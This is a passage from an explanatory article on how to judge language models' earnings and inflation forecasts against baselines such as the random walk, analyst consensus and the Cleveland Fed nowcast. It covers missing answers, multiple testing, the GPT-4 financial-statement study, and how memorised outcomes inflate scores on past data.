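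Using only shared questions solves this problem, but if a model declines to answer hard questions, the shared questions will be the easy ones. The evaluator could instead replace each missing answer with a default, but then the default affects the score. In earlier experiments with Kimi K2.5, Murphy found large gains from having the model keep a running summary of its evidence and current probability. But without the summary, the model submitted a forecast in only 6.2% of runs on market questions, against 82.4% with it, and failed runs without it counted as forecasts of 50%. The comparison was therefore mostly between forecasts and missing answers, and Murphy left these results out.

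When a model gives no answer, a good default is often to score the baseline in its place, since a user could still use last year's figure or the market price. The score then measures what the model would add in practice. The evaluator should report the share of missing answers separately, because a model that never answered would get a skill score of zero.

Earnings data can also be missing because a company failed. Lacina and colleagues included only companies that reported earnings for five more years, which leaves out those that went bankrupt in that time. This probably makes the analysts look better, because their forecasts were generally too optimistic even for the companies that survived.

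### Testing many models at once

If an evaluator tests 20 useless models against a baseline at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one result is significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each model has to pass at 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The stricter threshold makes real gains harder to detect. In the earlier example, reliably detecting a Brier gain of 0.01 would take about 1,500 questions, up from 800.

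The correction for multiple comparisons depends on which tests are counted. Murphy compared four AI systems with a baseline that used market prices where they existed and base rates elsewhere. Only Murphy's own system was significantly better than the baseline overall, with p below 0.01. That result remains significant if only the four overall tests are counted, since the Bonferroni threshold is then 0.0125. But Murphy also tested market questions, dataset questions and each question set separately, which makes about two dozen comparisons and lowers the threshold to about 0.002. Murphy calls the tests exploratory and did not adjust them. An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty about the threshold by naming one main comparison in advance.

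Leaderboards have the same problem even when they include no baseline, because they compare neighbouring models with each other. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairwise rankings on a popular leaderboard of language models and found that 11 were based on too few questions to detect the gap reliably. On a larger test with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the top ten still could not be detected reliably.

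*Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) compares many models using a procedure called the model confidence set. The procedure tests whether all the models are equally accurate. If they are not, it removes the worst one and tests the rest again, until it detects no difference in accuracy among those left. Any of the remaining models could be the best. An evaluator can include a baseline, such as the random walk or the market price, among the starting models. If the baseline is still in the final group, the evaluator has not shown that any of the models beats it.

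## Have language models beaten these baselines on company earnings?

Language models have beaten only some of these baselines. In the best-known test, GPT-4 predicted whether earnings would rise or fall more accurately than analysts did, and about as accurately as a model trained for the task. But always predicting a rise would have achieved roughly half of GPT-4's lead over the analysts. Language models do less well at predicting amounts. They come closer than a typical analyst less than half the time, and whether they do better than using last year's figure as the forecast depends on the error measure.

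### GPT-4 reads the accounts

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to predict whether a company's earnings per share would rise or fall the next year. They gave the model one company's accounts at a time: two years of balance sheets and three years of income statements, with no text, news or share prices. They removed the company's name and replaced the years with labels such as t and t−1. They did not train the model on the task.

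They tried two prompts. The short one contained only a request for a prediction. The longer one, a chain-of-thought prompt, set out the steps an analyst might follow: describe notable changes in the accounts, write down the formulas for key ratios and calculate them, interpret the results, and only then predict a rise or a fall.

The full sample has 150,678 yearly observations of 15,401 US companies from 1968 to 2021. The comparison with analysts uses 39,533 observations from 1983 on, each with at least three analysts' forecasts. Kim and colleagues took the median forecast issued within a month of the previous year's results and counted it as predicting a rise if it was above that year's earnings. They did the same with forecasts issued up to three and six months after the results, when analysts had also seen one or two quarterly reports.

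The trained models were a stepwise logit on 59 accounting variables, following Ou and Penman, a neural network on the same variables, and a second neural network on items from the two statements that GPT-4 saw. For each forecast year, Kim and colleagues retrained the models on data from the previous five years. The table's last column compares each accuracy with the accuracy from always predicting a rise, which is 55.5% in the full sample and 56.3% in the analyst sample.

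| Forecaster | Sample | Accuracy | Points above "always a rise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as last year | Analyst | 49.1% | −7.2 |
| Analysts, within one month | Analyst | 52.7% | −3.6 |
| Analysts, up to three months | Analyst | 56.0% | −0.4 |
| Analysts, up to six months | Analyst | 56.7% | +0.4 |
| GPT-4, short prompt | Analyst | 52.3% | −4.0 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought prompt | Analyst | 60.4% | +4.1 |
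| Stepwise logit | Full | 52.9% | −2.6 |
| Neural network, 59 variables | Full | 60.5% | +5.0 |
| Neural network, statement items | Full | 60.1% | +4.6 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought prompt | Full | 60.3% | +4.8 |

The longer prompt added eight percentage points to GPT-4's accuracy. The choice of model mattered about as much. Three models, all now old, received the same prompt on a random fifth of the full sample. GPT-4 was right 61.1% of the time, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 59.2% and the older GPT-3.5 52.3%.

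The tie with the neural networks is probably the most impressive result, because GPT-4 was not trained on past accounts labelled with what happened next. But accuracy depends heavily on which companies are tested. When Kim and colleagues restricted the test to companies from an earlier machine-learning study, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 64%, so accuracies from studies with different samples are not comparable.

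### Why a direction needs a different baseline

The random walk forecasts no change, so it cannot predict a direction. Kim and colleagues used a different naive rule, which predicts that a company's earnings will rise again if they rose last year. Its accuracy was 49.1%, slightly worse than a coin flip, which is unsurprising because unusually good and bad years tend to reverse slightly.

The obvious naive forecast of direction is whichever one is more common, here a rise. In the analyst sample, always predicting a rise would have been right 56.3% of the time, 3.6 points more often than the analysts' first-month forecasts. GPT-4 beat those forecasts by 7.6 points, so always predicting a rise would have closed almost half of that gap. This baseline also needs less hindsight than a base rate used as a probability, because the forecaster only has to know which direction is more common.

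A forecaster can score below the constant and still have useful information. From the accuracies and the shares of predicted and actual rises, one can work out how often each kind of prediction came true. Let p be the share of actual rises, q the share of predicted rises and A the accuracy. Then

Share of cases that are correctly predicted rises = (A + p + q − 1) / 2

For the first-month analysts, p is 0.563, q is 0.518 and A is 0.527, so the share of all cases in which analysts predicted a rise and earnings rose is 0.304. Earnings rose in 0.304 / 0.518, or 59%, of the cases in which analysts predicted a rise, and in 54% of the cases in which they predicted a fall. The predictions did separate companies whose earnings were more likely to rise from those whose earnings were less likely to, but so weakly that a rise was more likely than a fall whichever the analysts predicted.

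The logit has a similar problem. A model with well-calibrated probabilities predicts a fall only when a fall is more likely, so on average it cannot do worse than the constant. The logit did worse, so the probabilities it had learned from the previous five years were off by enough to put many companies on the wrong side of 50%.

Kim and colleagues also report F1 scores, a common measure for yes/no predictions:

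F1 = 2 × correct rises / (2 × correct rises + false rises + missed rises)

They stress that GPT-4's 63.5% on the full sample was higher than any trained model's. However, the formula gives no credit for correctly predicted falls. Always predicting a rise never misses one, so it earns

2 × 0.555 / (2 × 0.555 + 0.445) ≈ 71%

and beats GPT-4 and every other method in the comparison. F1 is useful when someone is looking for rare cases, such as fraud, and does not much care about the rest. Here the "positive" cases are the majority, and a high F1 score may just reflect a habit of predicting rises.

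Accuracy also depends on the year. GPT-4's four best years were 1972 and 1976 to 1978, when it was right 68–73% of the time. The formula for F1 can be rewritten as

F1 = 1 − (1 − A) / (p + q)

so the published accuracy and F1 score for a year reveal p + q. In those four years, the shares of actual and predicted rises averaged 71–73%. The formula does not give the two shares separately, but if they were similar, always predicting a rise would have done at least as well as GPT-4. In 2009, after the financial crisis, GPT-4's accuracy was 48.9%.

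Converting the predictions into probabilities gives a better idea of how much information they contain. On the full sample, earnings rose about 65% of the time when GPT-4 predicted a rise and 45% of the time when it predicted a fall. A forecaster who stated those two probabilities would have a Brier score of 0.237, against 0.247 for always stating the base rate of 55.5%, so the skill score is about 0.04. The same calculation for the first-month analysts gives a skill score of less than 0.01. Both skill scores are slightly too high because the probabilities come from the same outcomes used to score them. GPT-4's predictions clearly contained more information about the direction of earnings than the analysts' did, but neither contained much.

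### What a direction leaves out

A directional test treats a one-cent rise the same as a one-dollar rise. In the earlier example of a firm that earned $2.00 and then $2.12, the forecasts of $2.06, $2.16 and $2.20 all predicted a rise, so they would score equally.

It can even penalize a good forecast of the amount. Suppose a company earned $2.00 a share last year. It has a 60% chance of earning $2.05 this year, and a 40% chance of losing its largest customer and earning $1.50. The average outcome is

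0.6 × 2.05 + 0.4 × 1.50 = 1.83

A forecast of $1.83 minimizes an analyst's expected squared error, but a directional test counts it as a predicted fall, which will be wrong 60% of the time. A forecast of $2.05 gets the direction right more often, but its expected squared error is about two thirds larger. Because falls in earnings tend to be larger than rises, this conflict probably lowers the directional scores of some analysts, who publish amounts rather than directions. GPT-4 didn't face this conflict because it was prompted for the direction.

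Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each change in earnings would be large, moderate or small. It predicted the direction correctly 62.0% of the time when it expected a large change and 60.2% of the time when it expected a small one. These categories are too coarse to compare with a baseline that uses last year's earnings in dollars.

### How strong was the analyst baseline?

The analysts in this test look unusually pessimistic. They predicted a rise in only 51.8% of cases, while earnings rose in 56.3%. In the 2010 draft of the Bradshaw study, which also used the I/B/E/S database, analysts predicted a rise in 83% of cases at about the same point in the year. Bradshaw and colleagues left out companies that had just made a loss, but including them should not lower the share much, since analysts usually expect losses to shrink. The two studies also cover different years, but that seems unlikely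 to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points. The 52.7% figure may therefore understate how well analysts predict the direction of earnings.

A mismatch between definitions of earnings does not explain the result. Kim and colleagues derived the analysts' predicted direction from earnings adjusted for one-off items, then compared it with the change in earnings under standard accounting rules, because this combination gave the analysts a slightly higher accuracy. When they dropped the roughly 12% of cases in which the two measures of earnings moved in opposite directions, the analysts scored 53.2% and GPT-4 scored 60.2%.

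Analysts with the best records came closer to GPT-4. Kim and colleagues selected the 20% of analysts with the smallest average errors in the previous year, which a user could have done in advance. These analysts were right 56.8% of the time, significantly less often than GPT-4 and about as often as the constant forecast.

GPT-4's predictions also added information to the analysts'. In a regression that included both, a rise in earnings was 17 percentage points more likely when GPT-4 predicted one and 11 points more likely when analysts did, and both effects were statistically significant. GPT-4's predictions were most useful where analysts' errors were easiest to predict from a company's size, debt and other characteristics. In the quarter of cases where those errors were most predictable, the figures were 34 points for GPT-4 and 9 for the analysts. In the quarter where they were least predictable,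 the figures were 8 and 18.

However, this regression includes only whether the consensus predicted a rise in earnings, not how large a rise. A predicted rise of one cent counts the same as a predicted doubling, so GPT-4 may have received credit for information that was already in the analysts' numbers. A stricter test would include the size of the change analysts predicted.

Adding the text of GPT-4's analysis to the statement items raised a neural network's accuracy from 60.1% to 63.2%. That gain is much larger than the gap between GPT-4 and either neural network, which suggests that the written analysis may be more useful as an input to a trained model than as a replacement for one.

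### The withdrawn paper

Valeri Nikolaev withdrew the paper from the preprint server arXiv on February 20, 2025. There does not seem to be a public explanation, but SUERF, a European forum for economists and bankers, also withdrew a policy brief on the same research, *Large language models and the future of financial analysis* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev). SUERF's notice describes the brief's withdrawal as temporary, for revision at the author's request, and says SUERF will probably repost it. No revised version of the paper appears to have come out since.

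The last public draft, from November 2024, contains inconsistent figures. GPT-4 beats the neural network in all 54 years in the yearly results but trails it in the overall results, 60.31% to 60.45%. That is impossible if both sets of results cover the same companies. If the yearly results refer to the other neural network, GPT-4 also leads overall, but by only 0.19 points, even though most of its yearly leads are between 0.4 and 1.5 points.

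The F1 scores in the comparison with analysts are also inconsistent. With 56.3% actual rises, 55.5% predicted rises and an accuracy of 60.35%, GPT-4's F1 score should be 64.5%, but the draft gives 60.9%. The same calculation matches the published score for the full sample. The reason may be harmless, such as tables that cover slightly different sets of companies. Even so, a difference of one or two points in this draft deserves little weight, and GPT-4's lead over the constant is only four or five points.

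### Language models against analysts, in dollars

Studies in which the model predicts an amount avoid the problems of a directional target, and so far their results have been less favorable to language models. Kim and colleagues cite one, *The promise and peril of generative AI* (Li, Tu and Zhou, 2023), in which GPT read companies' earnings press releases and predicted earnings less accurately than analysts did. Press releases contain much more context than anonymous financial statements, so a lack of information does not obviously explain the poor result.

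More recent results are similar. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) tested several language models on forecasting EPS from the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The best models came closer to reported EPS than the median individual analyst in roughly 40–43% of cases. A model exactly as good as that analyst would have come closer about half the time. The median analyst is also easier to beat than the consensus, which averaging usually makes more accurate.

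The best models beat the most accurate analyst in 22–25% of cases, which sounds poor but may not be. The evaluator can only identify the most accurate analyst after the company reports, so no user could have followed that analyst's forecast in advance. If a model were simply one more analyst of equal ability among n others, its chance of beating them all would be

1 / (n + 1)

which is 25% with three analysts and 9% with ten. For companies with many analysts, a model that wins 22–25% of the time is doing better than an average member of the group by this measure, even though it loses to the median analyst more often than it wins.

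Both things can be true if the models' forecasts often differ from the analysts'. Only 41.1% of the models' forecasts fell within the range of the analysts' forecasts, while 35.0% were below it and 23.9% above. A forecaster outside the range usually loses, but wins outright when the company surprises everyone in that direction. Such a forecaster also tends to make different errors from the analysts, and combining forecasts is useful when their errors differ. Win rates alone cannot show whether combining them would help here, because they don't measure the size of the errors.

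*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* also tested forecasts that started from the consensus. This raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range to 59.5% but increased the errors against reported EPS. The larger errors are surprising, because the models had lost to the median analyst without the consensus. One-off charges might explain them, since reported EPS includes these charges and analysts usually leave them out. Forecasts that resemble the analysts' are not necessarily more accurate, so an evaluator should wait for the results rather than judge forecasts by their agreement with the consensus.

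### Gemini against last year's quarter

Only about a fifth of the companies listed in Warsaw have analysts covering them, so a language model could be useful there even if it only beat a forecast that repeats last year's figure. *Beating the Machine* (Kuryłek, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, with the seasonal random walk on 267 Polish companies. The main test covered the four quarters of 2019, or 1,068 forecasts.

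Gemini received each company's past quarterly EPS, several quarters of its stock-exchange announcements and five worked examples, with the company's name and ticker masked. The prompt told it to forecast revenues and costs, estimate the share of profit left after tax, find the number of shares, and calculate

EPS = (revenues − costs) × share left after tax / number of shares

In earlier papers on the earnings of Polish companies, Kuryłek tried exponential smoothing, neural networks and forecasting tools from Facebook, Amazon and Google, and none of them beat the seasonal random walk.

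The main error measure was the mean arctangent absolute percentage error:

MAAPE = average of arctan(|actual − forecast| / |actual|)

The arctangent limits each error to about 1.57, so a company that earns almost nothing cannot dominate the average. Lower is better.

| Measure, 2019 | Seasonal random walk | Gemini | Gemini's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAAPE | 0.687 | 0.725 | −0.06 |
| Average absolute error | 0.705 | 0.655 | 0.07 |
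| Root mean squared error | 0.937 | 0.861 | 0.08 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but they are not all in the same direction. Gemini also had the higher MAAPE in 2017 and 2018, though those differences were not significant. The errors are large on any measure, and an arctangent of 0.687 corresponds to missing actual earnings by 82%.

The measures can rank the same forecasts differently. Suppose one company earns 0.05 złoty a share and another earns 5.00. The seasonal random walk forecasts 0.06 and 4.00, and Gemini forecasts 0.10 and 4.40. The random walk is off by 20% on both, so its MAAPE is 0.20. Gemini is off by 100% on the first and 12% on the second, so its MAAPE is 0.45. But Gemini's average absolute error is 0.33 złoty, while the random walk's is 0.51, because Gemini's error is 0.40 złoty smaller on the second company and only 0.04 larger on the first. Kuryłek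 similarly suggests that the random walk did better on companies with very small earnings, while Gemini had smaller errors in złoty overall.

Both kinds of measure have flaws. MAAPE gives a lot of weight to companies that roughly break even, where a small error in złoty is a large percentage error. An error in złoty per share depends on how many shares a company has issued. If a company splits each share into ten, its EPS and the forecast errors fall by 90%, although the business hasn't changed. Dividing the errors by the share price would avoid both problems and make the results easier to compare with the American studies.

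The choice of settings slightly favoured Gemini. Kuryłek tried three values of the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, and kept the one with the lowest MAAPE in 2019, the test year itself. The errors were 0.743, 0.725 and 0.731. Gemini still lost on MAAPE. Its wins on the other two measures are less certain, because the same choice may have helped there and all the forecasts come from a single year.

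The adjusted seasonal random walk, which carries forward part of the latest quarter's change, might also have eliminated those wins. Gemini had the past figures it needed to make the same adjustment, so the comparison with a plain seasonal random walk cannot show whether it learned anything from the announcements or only used the past figures better. Running the model again without the announcements would help distinguish these explanations. Small, low-cost models have improved a great deal since Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the result is a poor guide to how a current model would do on the same companies.

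### Adding to what the share price already contains

An investor may care more about whether a model's forecasts contain information that the share price does not reflect than about whether they beat last year's earnings as a baseline. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) tested this with twelve OpenAI models released between 2021 and 2025. It treated each model as a summary of the public record at the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. From each model, it extracted outlook scores for about 7,000 US shares, adjusted to compare companies within the same sector.

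Analysts later revised their forecasts more favourably for companies with higher scores and raised their target prices by more. These companies' shares also had higher returns over the next month. The relationship held after Lehner and Lopez-Lira controlled for how highly the market valued each company and for standard factors that predict returns. In a regression that pooled all twelve models, the t-statistic was 6.02. This resembles an encompassing test with the market's valuation as the baseline, and the models' scores added information to that baseline.

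The result for analysts' revisions is weaker evidence than it may seem, because analysts update their forecasts late and on different days. A score that only reflected public news would therefore predict some of their revisions. Public news is a less likely explanation for the link with returns, because share prices react to it much faster. But twelve models provide only twelve dates, some close together, so the effective sample is much smaller than 7,000 shares times twelve.

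In the pooled regression, the scores worked better for companies with many analysts. Lehner and Lopez-Lira take this to mean that investors find it hard to combine information scattered across many documents, rather than that they overlook these companies. If so, language models may add the least for companies without analysts, where evaluators most need a substitute for the consensus, because less tends to be written about those companies.

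The study does not compare earnings forecasts with reported earnings. A high score could predict returns because the model is better at forecasting profits, or because the score reflects risks or investor moods that the controls miss.

To find out whether a current model beats the three baselines, an evaluator would have to ask it to forecast EPS in dollars and compare its errors with those of last year's figure, the consensus and a trained ratio-based model. The comparison would have to use the same companies and the same forecast date throughout. Each comparison so far has done only part of this.

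| Study | What the model predicted | Baselines | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Direction of annual EPS | Last year's direction, analysts, logit, neural networks | Whether a general model matches trained ones on direction, but not how large its errors are |
| Li, Tu and Zhou | Earnings, from press releases | Analysts | Whether a model that reads company news can match analysts |
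| *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* | EPS, from company filings | Individual analysts | How often a model comes closer than an analyst, but not by how much |
| Kuryłek | Quarterly EPS | Seasonal random walk | Whether a small model improves on last year's quarter where few analysts work |
| Lehner and Lopez-Lira | An outlook score | Market valuation and standard return factors | Whether a model's view adds to the share price, but not whether it forecasts earnings accurately |

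## How much of a good score could be memory of the outcome?

Memory could account for all of a language model's lead over a baseline if the model's training text covers the test years. Models can reproduce many published figures almost exactly, and neither hiding names nor telling the models to ignore later events reliably prevents this. When researchers collected inflation forecasts from GPT-4 Turbo in real time, the model did far worse against a standard benchmark than it had in simulated tests on past years.

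### Why old data favour the language model

A company's random walk forecast for 2019 is the same whether calculated today or in early 2019, because it uses only the company's 2018 earnings. A ratio-based model is equally safe from hindsight if the evaluator estimates its weights only on earlier years.

Even if an evaluator restricts the prompt to a company's 2018 accounts, the language model's training text may include the 2019 accounts and years of later articles about the company. The resulting inflation of the model's score is called look-ahead bias. It can occur even when the model can't reproduce the exact figure. For example, training on articles about how badly airlines did in 2020 would improve the model's forecasts for every airline that year.

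Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove in *The Memorization Problem* that a model's forecasts of outcomes it saw in training cannot show how well it would have forecast without seeing them. A correct forecast may reflect skill or recall, and a wrong one may reflect imitation of what people believed at the time rather than a lack of skill. So neither beating nor losing to the random walk on such outcomes shows whether a model can forecast.

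### What models remember

Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only the name of an economic series and a date, and asked it for the figure. The model's training text ended in October 2023. The table compares its average errors for dates from 1990 to September 2023 with those for the following 17 months.

| Figure requested | Average miss before the cutoff | Average miss after the cutoff |
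|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| US economic growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |

For monthly changes in US employment in the nine years before the cutoff, the average error was 0.00%. After the cutoff, it was 97%.

When the prompt includes recent values, the size of the error can fail to show that a model remembers the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave a model the previous two closes of the S&P 500, and its average miss was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. The errors are similar because the index moves little in a day, so even repeating the last close gives a small error. But the model got the direction of the daily change right 81% of the time before the cutoff and only 54% after it. Direction was a much better test of memory because the model could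 not get it by repeating the last close.

Their tests covered economic statistics and share prices, not EPS. Models probably remember less about an obscure company's profits than about the unemployment rate. In *AI's Predictable Memory in Financial Analysis*, Somoza, Didisheim and Fraschini (2025) found negligible bias in smaller models and in finer-grained data on share returns. Evaluators therefore need to test whether a model remembers the particular outcomes they are asking about.

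### Telling recall from inference

One approach is to look for knowledge that nobody could have inferred at the time. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, asked models to predict companies' risk factors from their earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. Some answers mentioned COVID-19 even though the calls were held before the pandemic. This is strong evidence of look-ahead bias, but the method only works for unforeseeable events, and few changes in a company's earnings are unforeseeable.

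Evaluators can also alter the input. Suppose a company has sales of $1,043 million and a profit of $87.2 million, and an evaluator changes these to $1,047 million and $87.5 million. The profit margin is 8.4% either way, so a forecast based on ratios should hardly change. But a model that had recognized the company from its exact figures might no longer do so. Bradford Levy's *Caution Ahead* (2025) used altered accounts, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that the models' accuracy fell to chance.

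Levy concludes that look-ahead bias may explain much of the apparent predictive power of commercial models. But *Caution Ahead* also found that language models reason very poorly with numbers. This complicates the result because altered accounts may no longer add up, which could make a model with weak arithmetic perform worse even if it had remembered nothing. Levy's result still casts doubt on the argument by Kim and colleagues that leakage is less likely to explain GPT-4's results because they gave it only anonymous figures.

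Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a more general test, which they revised in June 2026. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their recall score is the probability it gave to the two definite answers:

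Recall = P(up) + P(down)

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only Kodak's name, ticker and the date, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If an evaluator had shown it the headline about the loan, a correct forecast would have been very weak evidence that it could interpret news.

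The recall score alone does not show that memory affects the forecasts. To test this, Gao and colleagues had the model rate 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They then estimated, allowing for differences between companies and dates:

Next day's return = φ × rating + η × recall + δ × (rating × recall) + error

If δ is positive, the ratings predict returns better where the model remembers more. When the recall score was zero, a rating one step higher was associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher. When the score was one, the difference was 0.30 points. The average difference, ignoring recall, was 0.21 points, so the difference at a recall score of zero was about a third smaller.

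That third is only a rough estimate of how much memory contributed. Recall was highest in 2020, when headlines may have mattered more for share prices anyway. Gao and colleagues found no significant link between recall and predictive power for headlines from 2024, after the model's training text ended, but nearly every recall score for that year was close to zero, so the regression had too little variation and could hardly have found a link.

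The answers to the date-only question are simpler and stronger evidence of memory, because they predicted returns by themselves where recall was high, even though that prompt contained no news.

Memory was much rarer for corporate investment. When Gao and colleagues asked the model whether a company's capital expenditure had risen in a given quarter, the recall score was at least 0.95 in about 0.6% of cases, compared with 23% for share prices. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall still strengthened the model's investment forecasts by about 12%, compared with 32% for returns. An evaluator could ask similar questions about EPS if the provider reveals the probabilities of the model's answers.

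### Do the common remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore anything it learned after the forecast date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though there were at most six of these.

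Hiding names and dates works better in some cases, but a model can often identify the company from the remaining text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from an earnings call by Ethan Allen, a furniture maker. GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year from text that mentioned retail design centers and a recent change in tax law. It also identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft in every one of their anonymized calls. These companies are among the most written about in the world, so the method may work better for small ones. But even if a model cannot name a company, it may recognize the industry and the year, which could be enough to improve its forecast.

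Comparing forecasts with and without company names also fails to isolate the effect of memory. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2024) distinguishes look-ahead bias from distraction, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the reading of a headline. In the paper's tests, predictions were better with anonymized headlines than with the originals, even for dates covered by the training text. Suppose memory adds three percentage points to a model's accuracy and distraction subtracts four. Hiding the names then raises accuracy by one point, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that memory had no effect.

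A more elaborate method tries to suppress later knowledge while the model is answering. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small models, one trained on the material to forget and the other on material to keep. At each step of the answer, they adjust the large model's probability for every possible next word:

New probability ∝ large model's probability × (keep model's probability / forget model's probability)^α

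The exponent α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a large model, choosing between two possible takeover targets, gives 80% to the company that was later bought and 20% to the other. The forget model gives them 60% and 40%, and the keep model gives them 10% and 90%. With α = 1, the correction lowers the large model's probability for the company that was bought from 80% to 23%.

In tests on Google's Gemma 3, the method significantly reduced the model's recall of mergers, with almost no loss of general ability. But it can become unstable if the small models use a different answer format from the large one. It also leaves the large model's knowledge in place. Even if the correction stops the model from naming a takeover target, knowledge of later events may still influence its earnings forecasts.

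A model trained only on text from before the forecast date cannot remember the outcome. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of such models, each trained from scratch on text up to a different date. To check that no later text had slipped in, the researchers measured how well the models predicted newer writing. As expected, the predictions of the model with a 2020 cutoff got steadily worse for text written after 2020.

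They also compared models with earlier and later training cutoffs on the same share returns. For one version of DatedGPT, the return linked to its signals was 28.3 basis points when its training data could not have included the outcomes and 33.0 when it could. Look-ahead bias raised the model's measured performance by about 17%, but most of its predictive power remained without that bias. For PIT-4B, another model with a dated version, the increase was about 10%. These are small models, and larger ones probably memorize more.

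This remedy is too expensive for the most capable models. Merchant and Levy add that it may be impossible, because much of the text used to train today's models is recent. Even a good model trained on text from before 2015 would rely on techniques that nobody had in 2015. That matters to an investor who wants to know what profits were available at the time, but it matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the model can forecast.

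### Inflation forecasts in simulated and real time

Tests on past data have made language models look like strong economic forecasters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria e Castro and Leibovici (2024) found that inflation forecasts from PaLM, an older Google model, had smaller squared errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years from 2019 to 2023. The survey, a consensus of economists, is a demanding baseline. But PaLM's training text covered those years.

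*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, tested whether such results hold up in real time. Every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to forecast US consumer price inflation for the current month and each of the next 12. The prompt stated the date and told the model not to use later information. None of the outcomes existed yet, so the model could not have seen them.

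In October 2025, they sent the same model almost the same prompt with dates from January 2019 to April 2024, to simulate forecasts from the past. OpenAI had announced a knowledge cutoff of April 2023 for the model, so the simulated forecasts fall on both sides of it.

The baseline was the Cleveland Fed's nowcast, a daily estimate of the current month's inflation published before the official figure comes out. Alam and colleagues averaged each forecaster's estimates within the month. The ratio in the table is GPT-4 Turbo's squared error divided by the Cleveland Fed's, so a ratio above 1 means GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate.

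| Period | GPT-4 Turbo's average squared error | Cleveland Fed's average squared error | Ratio | GPT-4 Turbo wrong on direction | Cleveland Fed wrong on direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, January 2019 to April 2023 | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Simulated, May 2023 to April 2024 | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Real time, May 2024 to June 2025 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

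Alam and colleagues call the simulated forecasts comparable to existing benchmarks. That is a little generous even for the period before the cutoff, when the model's squared error was more than twice the Cleveland Fed's. In that period, though, the model followed the large swings in inflation and predicted the direction of change nearly as well as the Cleveland Fed did. After the cutoff, it got the direction wrong more often than right.

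The longer forecasts also became less responsive to events. Before the cutoff, the 12-month forecasts predicted a rise when inflation was unusually low and a fall when it was high. In real time, they started from about the same level and followed almost the same path regardless of when the model made them.

Some of the simulated forecasts look like direct recall. Alam and colleagues asked the model to forecast inflation a year ahead as if it were May 2021. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, yet 17.5% of the forecasts were exactly 8.6%, close to the actual May 2022 figure of 8.53%.

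Besides having no memory of the outcomes, the model may have done worse after the cutoff because it had no internet access and couldn't see recent news, including the latest inflation figures. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten web search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become more accurate, which suggests that missing news was not the whole problem. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and current ones with better search may forecast inflation much better, but they could still get misleadingly good scores on past years by remembering the outcomes.

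### Using the baseline as a detector

Looking only at GPT-4 Turbo's own errors would have hidden the problem, because its average squared error fell by about 63%, from 0.217 before the cutoff to 0.080 in real time. Inflation had become much steadier and easier to predict, and the Cleveland Fed's error fell by almost 90%.

An evaluator can calculate the model's skill score for each month or quarter, against any baseline that has no look-ahead bias, and plot the scores on both sides of the cutoff. If memory was inflating the scores, they should drop at the cutoff. In *ChatMacro*, the skill score was −1.2 before the cutoff, −11.8 in the following year and −6.3 in real time.

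The result depends on how the evaluator measures the Cleveland Fed's lead over the model. The model's squared error exceeded the Cleveland Fed's by 0.119 before the cutoff and by 0.069 in real time, so the difference suggests that the model was catching up. Alam and colleagues prefer the ratio of the two errors because the level of inflation had changed. But a ratio can become very large when the baseline's error is close to zero, so it helps to plot both the difference and the ratio.

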